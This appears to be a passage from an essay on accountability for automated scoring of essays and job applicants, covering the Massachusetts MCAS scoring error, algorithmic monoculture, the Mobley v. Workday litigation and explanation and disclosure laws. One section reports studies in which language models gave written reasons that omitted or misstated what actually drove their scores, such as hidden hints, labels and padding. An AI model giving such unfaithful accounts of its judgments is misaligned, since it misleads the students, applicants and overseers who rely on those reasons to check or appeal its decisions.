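Those 1,400 essays came from 145 districts, an average of nearly ten per district. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) gives the state's average as only one or two students per district. That may have been the typical number, with many more in a few large districts. Either way, most districts would have had too few wrong scores for anyone to see a pattern, and the problem was discovered because a teacher looked closely at individual essays.

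Massachusetts uses a computer to help score essays on its state tests. The state education department's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025) calls this "automated computer scoring", a term that covers older trained scoring programs as well as language models. News reports called the scorer AI. In grades 3 to 8, the computer gives the first score and people also score 10% of the essays. In grade 10, a computer and a person both score every essay.

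If the faulty scores were all in the lower grades and the human checks were random, about 140 of the affected essays should also have had a human score. A difference as large as the one in Lowell would have been hard to miss in those essays. The checks may have happened before the fault began, or nobody may have followed up the differences in time. Random checks are good at measuring how often a scorer is wrong, but they protect individual students only if someone responds to a large disagreement by searching for similar cases.

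The same fault could do more damage where fewer people check the scores. ClassCloud, an education newsletter, reports that machines alone scored about 90% of the essays on New Jersey's state tests in one recent year.

### Why hiring has so few public records

People outside the scoring systems found these problems because they could compare a judgment with the work. Neubig had both the reviews and his own paper, the Lowell teacher could read an essay next to its score, and Texas districts had a procedure for requesting a second opinion.

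Rejected job applicants usually have no such records. The employer may send a short email without a score, a reason or any sign that software was involved. Applicants don't know who else applied, so they can't tell whether the employer passed them over for someone less qualified. They also have no equivalent of a school district, which sees hundreds of results at once and can notice when several look wrong.

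Employers and their suppliers hold the records that would show such errors, but they have little reason to publish them. Applications contain private information, the scoring method may be a trade secret, and a published error could become evidence in a lawsuit. New York City's rule requiring bias audits of some hiring tools is a partial exception. Outsiders therefore learn about hiring software in use mostly from companies that cooperate with researchers, as PSG did with its voice interviews, or from people who sue.

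An employer could still produce a useful record without naming any applicant. It could mix a random sample of the applications its software rejected with some that the software passed, and have recruiters judge them all without knowing which were which. If the employer published how often the recruiters would have interviewed someone the software rejected, applicants would have at least as much information as Texas families get about test scores.

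## Arguments about what an explanation and an appeal require

To challenge a machine's judgment, a rejected applicant must know that the employer used a machine, know the grounds for the decision, have a way to contest them, and have someone who must answer for the result. If any of these is missing, there is an accountability gap.

Suppose Leila applies for a bookkeeping job. Software misreads the dates on her résumé, records three years of work as a gap and gives her a low score, and the employer rejects her. The rejection email mentions the gap, invites corrections and names the manager responsible, but doesn't mention the software. Leila replies with the correct dates and assumes that someone read her résumé carelessly. She has no reason to change the layout that caused the error, so the next employer's software may misread her résumé too.

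Now suppose the employer discloses the software, offers an appeal and names the manager, but says only that other candidates were a better match. Leila knows her résumé is accurate, so her appeal will probably discuss her skills and never mention the dates. Or she may learn about the software, the gap and the manager only after the employer has filled the job, when it is too late to change the outcome.

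An online form might let Leila correct the dates and have her application reconsidered, while the employer blames the software company, which blames the employer's settings. But nobody would have to look for the other applicants whose dates the software misread.

How much an explanation should contain depends on what Leila wants to do with it. She can correct an error if she knows what the system recorded about her, but she needs different information to know what to improve. Even with both kinds of information, she couldn't tell whether the employer discriminates, because that depends on how it treated other people.

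### Do a model's reasons explain its score?

Many AI graders return a score with written reasons that seem to explain it. A language model writes its output one piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on the text before it. If the score comes first, the written reasons can't have produced it. They may still be accurate, because the score may have been based on the same weaknesses they describe.

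Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, built an essay scorer that works this way. They gave Llama 3.1 70B school essays with scores from human raters and prompted it for a one-sentence reason for each score. They then trained a much smaller model to write a score followed by a reason of this kind. One essay about patience had 2 out of 6 for content, and the reason Llama generated was that the essay offered a "brief and somewhat superficial anecdote". That is a fair description, but Llama produced it to justify a human rater's score without access to the rater's reasons.

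Training on these reasons made the small model's scores more accurate, and Do and colleagues report that putting the score before the reasons improved both. A school that chooses a grader by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that writes its reasons after the score, which means the reasons can't have produced the score.

Asking a model for its reasons before the score lets the reasons influence the score, but they can still omit other things that influenced it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and others in which models used hidden hints to reach an answer and didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic found the same problem in 2025 in newer models built to reason at length.

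Tapwal and colleagues asked five small open-weight models, all from 2024 or earlier, to judge two summaries of the same document. One language model had written both summaries with the same content, but the researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older program. When the researchers swapped the labels after the models had judged the summaries, their verdicts changed 76 to 85% of the time.

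In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. This moved verdicts towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30 to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail. A losing writer who read such an explanation would not learn that the other summary's length may have affected the verdict.

The judges did better under a stricter procedure, in which they first wrote notes on each summary, with quotations, and then had to score from those notes without changing them. Padding now moved verdicts by at most 2 points, and new labels changed only 5 to 22% of them. Some of the improvement comes from the judges calling far more ties, which is the right answer for two equal summaries. These tests don't show whether the judges still pick the better of two unequal summaries. The procedure would help with appeals either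 way, because a student can check a quotation against the essay.

Researchers can also test stated reasons by removing the evidence they cite. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, had models rate teachers' feedback to pupils from 1 to 7, using transcripts of elementary maths lessons. The models also listed the ten sentences that mattered most. The researchers deleted those sentences one at a time and measured each change in the rating:

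$$\Delta_i = f(x_{i-1}) - f(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the transcript without the first $i$ sentences on the list, and $f$ is the model's rating. Deleting the sentences that language models had listed changed ratings only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers also used SHAP, a statistical method that estimates how much each sentence contributes to a score, on smaller models trained for the task. Deleting the sentences that SHAP picked had larger and more consistent effects.

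This test favours SHAP, which is designed to find the sentences that change a score. A transcript could also contain more than 200 sentences, many of them similar, so removing ten might barely change a model's rating even if its list was accurate. The result is still a problem for appeals, because a teacher could show that the model had misread every sentence on its list and get the same rating again.

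Specific comments seem to be the least reliable. *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) describes an AI system that grades language learners' speech. The reasons it gave were consistent with its own score for a whole sentence, but they often failed to identify which word or sound was wrong. One comment placed an error in the "second letter" of "troops", although the learner had spoken the word.

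A model's reasons can also look right without explaining its score. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) reports that the reasons GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave for essay scores closely resembled those of human raters. This suggests the reasons were sensible, but a model could describe an essay's weaknesses well and still have lowered the score for something else.

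Many appeals can be decided by checking whether the stated reasons are true and justify the score. If the stated reason for a low mark is that an essay ignores the opposing view, the student can point to the paragraph that discusses it, regardless of how the model arrived at the mark. But an applicant's name may have lowered the score even when the stated reasons are plausible. Ruling this out requires an identity-swap test, which usually only the employer or its supplier can run.

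### Human markers can't fully explain themselves either

Institutions ask people to give reasons for their decisions, partly so that others can check the decisions against the rules, even though those reasons may be incomplete. A lecturer can't fully explain why an essay deserves 62 and not 65, and a recruiter may not notice that an accent affected a decision. It may therefore seem unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person.

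*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a case from Thailand's bar exam in which three examiners scored the same answer 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law. The one who gave it 7 noticed the omission but accepted the section as implied. These comments may not fully record the examiners' thinking, but they show what the two disagreed about, and an appeal panel could settle it. Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the answer 5.5, also noted the missing section, so its reasons would have been just as useful to a panel.

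One reply to the objection is that a panel can question a person. It can show the harsh examiner a similar answer that got a better mark, ask why the marks differed and expect consistent marking afterwards. People can question a model too, but its reply is new text, not a memory of how it scored the work. The model may also reverse a correct verdict for a bad reason, as the model judges in Tapwal and colleagues' study did when the labels changed.

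Testing a model repeatedly with one detail changed could reveal more than interviewing an examiner, but it doesn't help an applicant who has no access to the system and nobody to run the tests.

The stronger reply is that different people make different mistakes. The three examiners' scores were up to seven points apart, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro were within half a point of each other. The human marks look worse on this one answer, which may not be typical. But a candidate marked by an unusually harsh examiner has a good chance of getting a better mark from another one. If the models are wrong, a second model will probably repeat the mistake, as Corsi and colleagues found with psychology assignments.

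### Five employers and one model

Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects a qualified applicant with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the applicant is

$$0.3^5 = 0.00243$$

or 0.24%. If they share one model that gives all of them the same answer, the chance is 30%. The average number of wrongful rejections per applicant is 1.5 either way, but the shared model concentrates them on the same people. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants, it would shut out 300 from all five employers, compared with about two if the errors were independent.

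In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and raise the concern that this could lock some applicants out of the market. One employer with an odd preference does limited harm, because the applicant can try elsewhere. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that exclusion from the whole market is unfair even if the system is accurate overall.

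Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the effect:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every employer rejects}}{\text{product of the employers' rejection rates}}$$

A value of 1 is what independent decisions would produce. In the example, $H$ is 0.3/0.00243, or about 123.

The example exaggerates the contrast. Human recruiters often look for the same things and share the same prejudices, so their errors aren't independent. Employers that share a language model may give it different instructions, and its answers can vary between runs. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it.

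Even partial overlap matters a lot, though. If the five decisions were identical for one applicant in five and independent for everyone else, the chance of five wrongful rejections would be

$$0.2\times0.3 + 0.8\times0.00243 \approx 0.062$$

which is about 25 times the chance with independent errors. Better accuracy alone wouldn't solve the problem either. A shared model that was wrong only 10% of the time would still shut out 10% of qualified applicants.

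The best evidence from real hiring concerns an older kind of software. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. On average, pymetrics recommended against 42% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation every time. If the recommendations had been independent, with a 42% chance of a negative one for each position, about 3% would have.

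Only a few applicants were scored by exactly the same model at two employers. More often, different models used the same game results, which pymetrics reused for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant for most of a year.

These figures don't show that the rejections were wrong. Independent recruiters would also keep rejecting the weakest applicants, and the researchers had no separate measure of quality. They point out that when Kline and colleagues sent employers invented applicants, rejection by every employer was about as common as chance would predict. But Kline and colleagues had designed those applicants to be equally appealing, which removed an ordinary reason for employers to reject the same people.

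Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the exclusion argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. In the five-employer example, about 998 of 1,000 applicants get at least one acceptance if errors are independent, compared with 700 under the shared model, so the example assumes almost 300 extra jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job either way, because an employer that loses its first choice hires the next person on its list. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and fix in one shared model than in many separate ones.

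This is a good objection to the arithmetic as a claim about unemployment, but it is weaker in education, where one student can pass without taking another's place. Suppose a model's marks for a student are typically 5 points off in each of five modules. If the errors are independent, the student's average will typically be off by about 2.2 points. If the model makes the same error every time because it marks down the student's style, the average will be off by 5.

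The objection also doesn't remove the need for an appeal. An applicant whom one employer misjudges can apply elsewhere, but if every employer's software misreads Leila's résumé, her only remedy is to have the error corrected.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that hire one person each, using either their own evaluators or a more accurate shared algorithm. Their main result is a proof that, under certain conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the algorithm and yet hire worse people overall than if both had used their own evaluators. This happens because the second firm has to take the runner-up from the same flawed list, whereas a separate evaluation would have reassessed the remaining candidates. The loss may be modest, since *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

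Creel's preferred remedy is for firms to add some randomness to their screening. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* offers a reason for this, arguing that people with a claim to something have a serious complaint if it was "never on the cards" that they would get it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants aren't equally qualified, so their claims to a job aren't equal. A lottery among applicants with nearly equal scores would largely avoid this objection, and the employer would lose little by it.

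### Responsibility without control

Organisations often respond to such worries by promising that a person will make the final decision. Critics argue that this person may take the blame without real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In hiring, a recruiter who approves the software's list for one position could sign about 1,000 rejections without reading any of those applications. Positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications, which would take about 80 hours to read at two minutes each. The 2026 study assumes that people with a negative recommendation were very likely to be rejected without further consideration.

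*The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) gives the example of an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words for one assignment and writes 200 words of feedback on each. That is 75,000 words to read and 10,000 to write. AI can write the feedback, but an instructor who wants to check it still has to read the essays. A university that cuts marking hours below the time this reading takes has decided to leave some marks unchecked, even if someone signs them.

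There is still a case for holding the reviewer responsible, because it gives the reviewer a reason to check and the applicant someone to ask. It is also fair when the reviewer chose to use AI and could have done the work without it. ICLR reviewers, for example, must take responsibility for what a language model writes for them. Holding a recruiter responsible is much less fair when the employer chose the software, set the cut-off and allows 30 seconds per applicant.

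Responsibility can also get lost between a supplier and its clients, because the supplier can truthfully cite an overall figure while an employer may never calculate the one for its own job. Across all positions, the supplier pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. American regulators usually look for a group selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, and this gap is too small to meet that threshold. But when the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6% of them fell below the threshold for Black applicants by more than chance would explain.

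Blame should therefore depend on what each party could have seen and changed. A recruiter with Leila's résumé open could have noticed the three years of work that the software missed, and would share the blame for not looking. But if the recruiter saw only a low score and the words "employment gap", the employer should answer for the rejection, because it decided what the recruiter would see.

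## Lawsuits and disclosure laws

American courts are starting to decide who is legally responsible for a rejection when an employer uses another company's software. The main case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in a California federal court in February 2023. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) calls it the first case to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software. The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. For nearly four years, the parties have mostly argued about who may sue and how those people could show that the software scored them.

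### The claims against Workday

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and experience in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday's platform, which employers use to collect and screen applications, and that every employer turned him down. He applied for one of them, at the insurance company Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

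Mobley claims that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday denies this and says its technology assesses only job qualifications.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let his claims of disparate impact continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In a disparate impact case, applicants have to identify a specific practice and show that it causes worse results for a protected group, but they don't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

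Lin had no score to examine, so she relied on the number of rejections, their timing and Mobley's allegation that Workday trained its tools on biased data. She found that together these made it plausible that software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications.

### How a software vendor can be liable

Workday argued that the laws against job discrimination don't cover a company that only sells software. Lin accepted the first version of this argument in January 2024, but Mobley rewrote his complaint and she let it go ahead six months later. Her reasoning, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), has four steps:

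1. The federal laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer.
2. A company can be an agent if an employer hands it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.
3. Mobley plausibly alleges that Workday's customers have done this, because its software recommends some applicants and rejects others.
4. Nothing in the laws exempts an agent that does the task with software.

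Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

This is a good argument for holding vendors responsible, and Lin sensibly limits it to software that does more than apply rules the employer chose. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age, for example, the spreadsheet's vendor would not be an agent in her view. She also rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers.

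At that stage, a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. The ruling therefore means that a vendor can be liable for what its screening software does, but it does not establish that Workday is liable.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people aged 40 or over to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant meets that description only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and did not recommend hiring, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

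Workday replied that it doesn't recommend anyone, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a Workday feature that compares an application with a job advert and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that someone with a "low" match could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software never rejects anybody by itself. She left the parties to work out whether a "fair" or "good" match should count too.

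Workday also objected that each employer decides whether to switch on the AI features and how much weight to give them. Lin answered that the group already excludes people who applied to employers that had the features switched off, and that one set of statistics could show whether the system disadvantages older applicants overall. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard. The ruling only let him notify other applicants.

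On 6 March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, HR Dive (2026) reports. Workday had pointed out that Congress failed to pass amendments that would have explicitly covered applicants, and that two federal appeals courts agree with its reading. A higher court could therefore still disagree with Lin.

In the same ruling, Lin dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer, because the complaint didn't explain how the software could discriminate against physical disabilities. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, agreed that screening software was unlikely to detect cancer or asthma. The plaintiffs supplied an explanation three weeks later, alleging that the tools use interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns of treatment and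 recovery, all of which often go with illness.

Lin allowed that claim in June 2026, along with the claims under California law. According to Maatman and colleagues, she held that under state law Workday would be responsible for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

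The disability claim seems plausible, since software can easily detect an employment gap and a recruiter might never learn the reason for it. But the plaintiffs have not yet had to prove that Workday's tools count such gaps against applicants.

### Workday's November 2026 filings

The plaintiffs asked for class status in September 2026, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). The age claim covers only people who join it, whereas a class normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Class status would therefore matter a lot for people who don't know what happened to their applications.

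Workday filed two responses on 10 November. One opposes the classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes from both. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. It adds that the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data.

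Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of people who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday and its customers handed over contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin is due to hear these arguments on 9 March 2027.

If Workday is right about the expert, the age claim has a serious gap, since proving disparate impact requires comparing age groups. Workday's argument that humans made every decision is weaker, because Lin's theory of the case requires only that the software took part in the decision, not that it rejected applicants automatically. Recruiters also often follow an AI's ranking when candidates look similar.

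### Proving that the software scored anyone

An applicant who joined the age claim could not simply ask Workday for a score. The court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up a procedure with three stages:

1. Applicants list online every employer to which they have applied through Workday since September 2020.
2. An outside administrator compares the list with Workday's record of employers that used its AI features, and tells applicants whether they may join.
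3. The lawyers ask those employers whether the software recommended each person who joined.

At the last stage, it is up to the plaintiffs to prove that the AI did not recommend them.

Applicants had to remember and type in the employers' names because Workday didn't want to reveal its customers. Lin accepted in a *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that publishing even a general customer list could harm the company, though she made Workday pay for the extra work of matching misspelt names. Someone who has sent 200 applications over five years will probably forget a few, and the AI may have scored one of those.

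The lawyers also disclose the name of anyone who joins to the employers on that person's list, so people still looking for work have to let possible future employers know about the lawsuit. Some will have stayed out for that reason. The plaintiffs' lawyers could advertise on social media but not on Workday's own platform, which the applicants had used.

A rejection in the middle of the night is weak evidence that AI judged an applicant, though it is the best clue most applicants have. A simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting everyone who answers "no" to a question about a required licence, can also trigger an email at 2 a.m. Lin's definition excludes people whom software rejected solely on criteria the employer chose, but applicants can't tell that kind of rejection from one made by AI.

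Workday says the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the features. Workday presents the matching outcomes as a sign that its AI made no difference. That doesn't follow, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence anyway, and a tool could still have moved many of them down the list.

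The information needed for a real test is split between Workday, whose servers hold the applications and scores, and the employers, who know whom they interviewed. Workday's contracts normally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data, but they make an exception for court orders, and Workday confirmed in court that it can retrieve an applicant's skills-match score if the customer consents. Possibly nobody recorded applicants' ages, but Lin suggested estimating them from graduation years. The obstacles to comparing older and younger applicants' scores are therefore mainly legal and organisational, at least for the skills-match feature.

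If such a comparison showed that older applicants get lower scores, the reason might be that their skills match fewer of the adverts they answer, rather than their age. An identity-swap test, which changes only the graduation year on the same applications, would help to separate these explanations. The parties could run one on Workday's own system if the court ordered it.

Insurance Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there have been few lawsuits. One explanation it reports is that many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI. Bussing advises employers to audit their results by protected group but admits they have a reason not to, since "the problem with looking" is that they may find something.

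### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

In the January 2026 suit against Eightfold, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik argue that the company's scores are consumer reports, the legal term for the kind of file that credit bureaus and background-check companies sell. This argument doesn't depend on proving discrimination. According to HR Dive, they allege that Eightfold built reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, using personal information from unverified outside sources.

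The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, requires an employer to tell a job applicant and get written permission before obtaining a consumer report on them. The employer also has to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of the report. If the applicant disputes an error, the company that made the report has to investigate, normally within 30 days.

These rights would close much of the accountability gap. Leila, the hypothetical bookkeeper whose three years of work the software recorded as an employment gap, would see the mistake before her rejection became final and could have it corrected at the source. She would not need to know how the software had scored anyone else.

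The argument's strength depends on whether Eightfold gathers information about people from many places and sells employers a rating, much like a background-check company, or only processes the résumés employers send it, more like a supplier of office software. Eightfold disputes the plaintiffs' account and says it uses data that candidates share or customers provide.

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees credit reporting, advised that scores of this kind could be consumer reports. It withdrew that advice in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The law did not change, so a court can still accept the argument that the scores are consumer reports, but applicants can no longer rely on the agency to make it for them.

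### The complaint about HireVue

D.K.'s case against Intuit and HireVue began in March 2025, when the ACLU filed an administrative complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. The complaint alleges that D.K., who is deaf, asked for human captioning in her interview and that Intuit refused. Intuit denies the claims.

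HireVue replied that Intuit didn't use its AI assessment. If that is true, it undermines the allegation that software scored a faulty transcript, but it doesn't settle the complaint about captions. D.K. had no way to check, because a recorded interview looks the same to the applicant whether a person or a program assesses it. The main advantage of complaining to an agency rather than writing to the employer is that an agency can ask both companies for their records.

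She was also unusual in being given a reason. Without the email about her listening, she would have had much less cause to suspect that her deafness had counted against her.

### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruiting without any human involvement as an example.

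Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation has to let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. People can also ask to see the data an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected, whether or not a machine made the decision.

The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid, since an employer might have a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. A recruiter who approves 1,000 rejections without opening the applications seems to be drawing strongly on the scores, but the case concerned credit, and a court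 would still have to apply the ruling to hiring.

In February 2025, the same court ruled on what people can learn about such a decision (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too low. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data had been used and how.

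An organisation doesn't have to publish its algorithm, but handing over a complicated formula is not enough to explain a result. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

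This standard suits Leila's problem well. An employer could rerun her application with the correct dates and tell her that her score would have risen from 2 to 4. A rerun is also more reliable than a language model's written reasons for a score, if the employer repeats it enough times to rule out chance.

The ruling helps less with group bias, because it entitles Leila to an explanation of her own result only.

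The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, covers systems as well as individual decisions. It classes AI as high-risk if organisations use it to screen or evaluate job applicants, decide admissions or evaluate what students have learned. These organisations must tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them, and must assign competent people to oversee it. Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

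Those duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates in the city about a tool at least ten business days before using it, and list the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day.

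The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex and race:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. In the pymetrics data, the ratio of overall recommendation rates for Black and White applicants was 0.90. Most auditors would find that reassuring, but the ratio was below 0.8 for some positions. The city lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a published ratio can hide low ratios for particular positions.

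The audits also leave out age and disability. A tool could pass every year and still discriminate in the ways that Mobley's age claim and D.K.'s complaint allege. The law doesn't require employers to tell candidates why they were rejected. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process, but under the city's rules the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Few employers seem to have followed even these modest rules. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. The researchers' main criticism is that an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law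 from one that has no such tool.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, staff sent about three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

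Two complaints from a city of more than eight million people are not evidence that employers comply, because applicants can complain only if they know about the tool, and the most likely violation is failing to tell them. A regulator would do better to inspect the software of randomly chosen employers.

### State laws

Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants before using AI to analyse their video interviews, explain in general terms how the AI works and get their consent. A wider law, in force since January 2026, also bans employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally. It requires them to give notice that they use AI, but not to give rejected applicants reasons.

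California has two sets of rules. Civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 make clear that discrimination law covers automated hiring tools, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The record-keeping requirement could help future plaintiffs more than a notice would, because it preserves the kind of scores that Mobley's lawyers have struggled to obtain. From January 2027, separate privacy regulations will require larger businesses to tell people when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision such as hiring. People will be able to ask how the system reached its result. In some cases they will be able to opt out, or appeal to a person instead.

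Colorado passed the most ambitious state law in 2024. It would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by AI. Legislators delayed it to the end of June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care but keeps many of the protections for individuals. After an adverse decision, people can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable.

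That trade isn't obviously bad for applicants. A duty of care protects people even if they never complain, and most won't. But a regulator would have had to enforce it, and New York's experience shows how weak enforcement can be.

According to Mills, a Connecticut law known as SB 5 has barred employers since October 2026 from defending against discrimination claims by saying that AI made the decision. The provision may change less than it seems to, since Lin reasoned in 2024 that federal law already stops employers from avoiding liability by delegating decisions. It also helps only applicants who have found enough evidence to bring a claim.

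The table compares what each set of rules gives the person being judged. Several apply only to certain employers or kinds of tool.

| Rules | Notice of AI | Reasons | Human review | Correction of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Main elements of the decision | Oversight, but no individual right to a review | No |
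| New York City | Yes, in advance | No | No | No |
| Illinois | Yes | No, only a general explanation before video interviews | No | No |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Yes, in advance | On request | Sometimes | Yes |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | After an adverse decision | Where commercially reasonable | Yes |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it applies | Yes, with consent | Copy of the report | No | Yes |

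Notice is the most common right, but it is the least useful on its own. An applicant told that an employer "may use automated tools" learns almost nothing, because so many employers could write the same sentence. Notice becomes useful when the applicant can also see the data behind the score, but much of the American law that provides this access has not yet taken effect or may not apply.

### Students and authors

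In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. It held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are both personal data, so candidates in the EU can generally ask for copies. They can't use their right to correct personal data to improve their answers afterwards, but they can use it if, for instance, the examiners mixed up two scripts.

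The same reasoning should apply to comments and scores that a language model produces. Article 22 would probably apply if a model marked an exam without human involvement and the result decided whether someone qualified. A mark on a weekly exercise is unlikely to have a significant enough effect for the article to apply.

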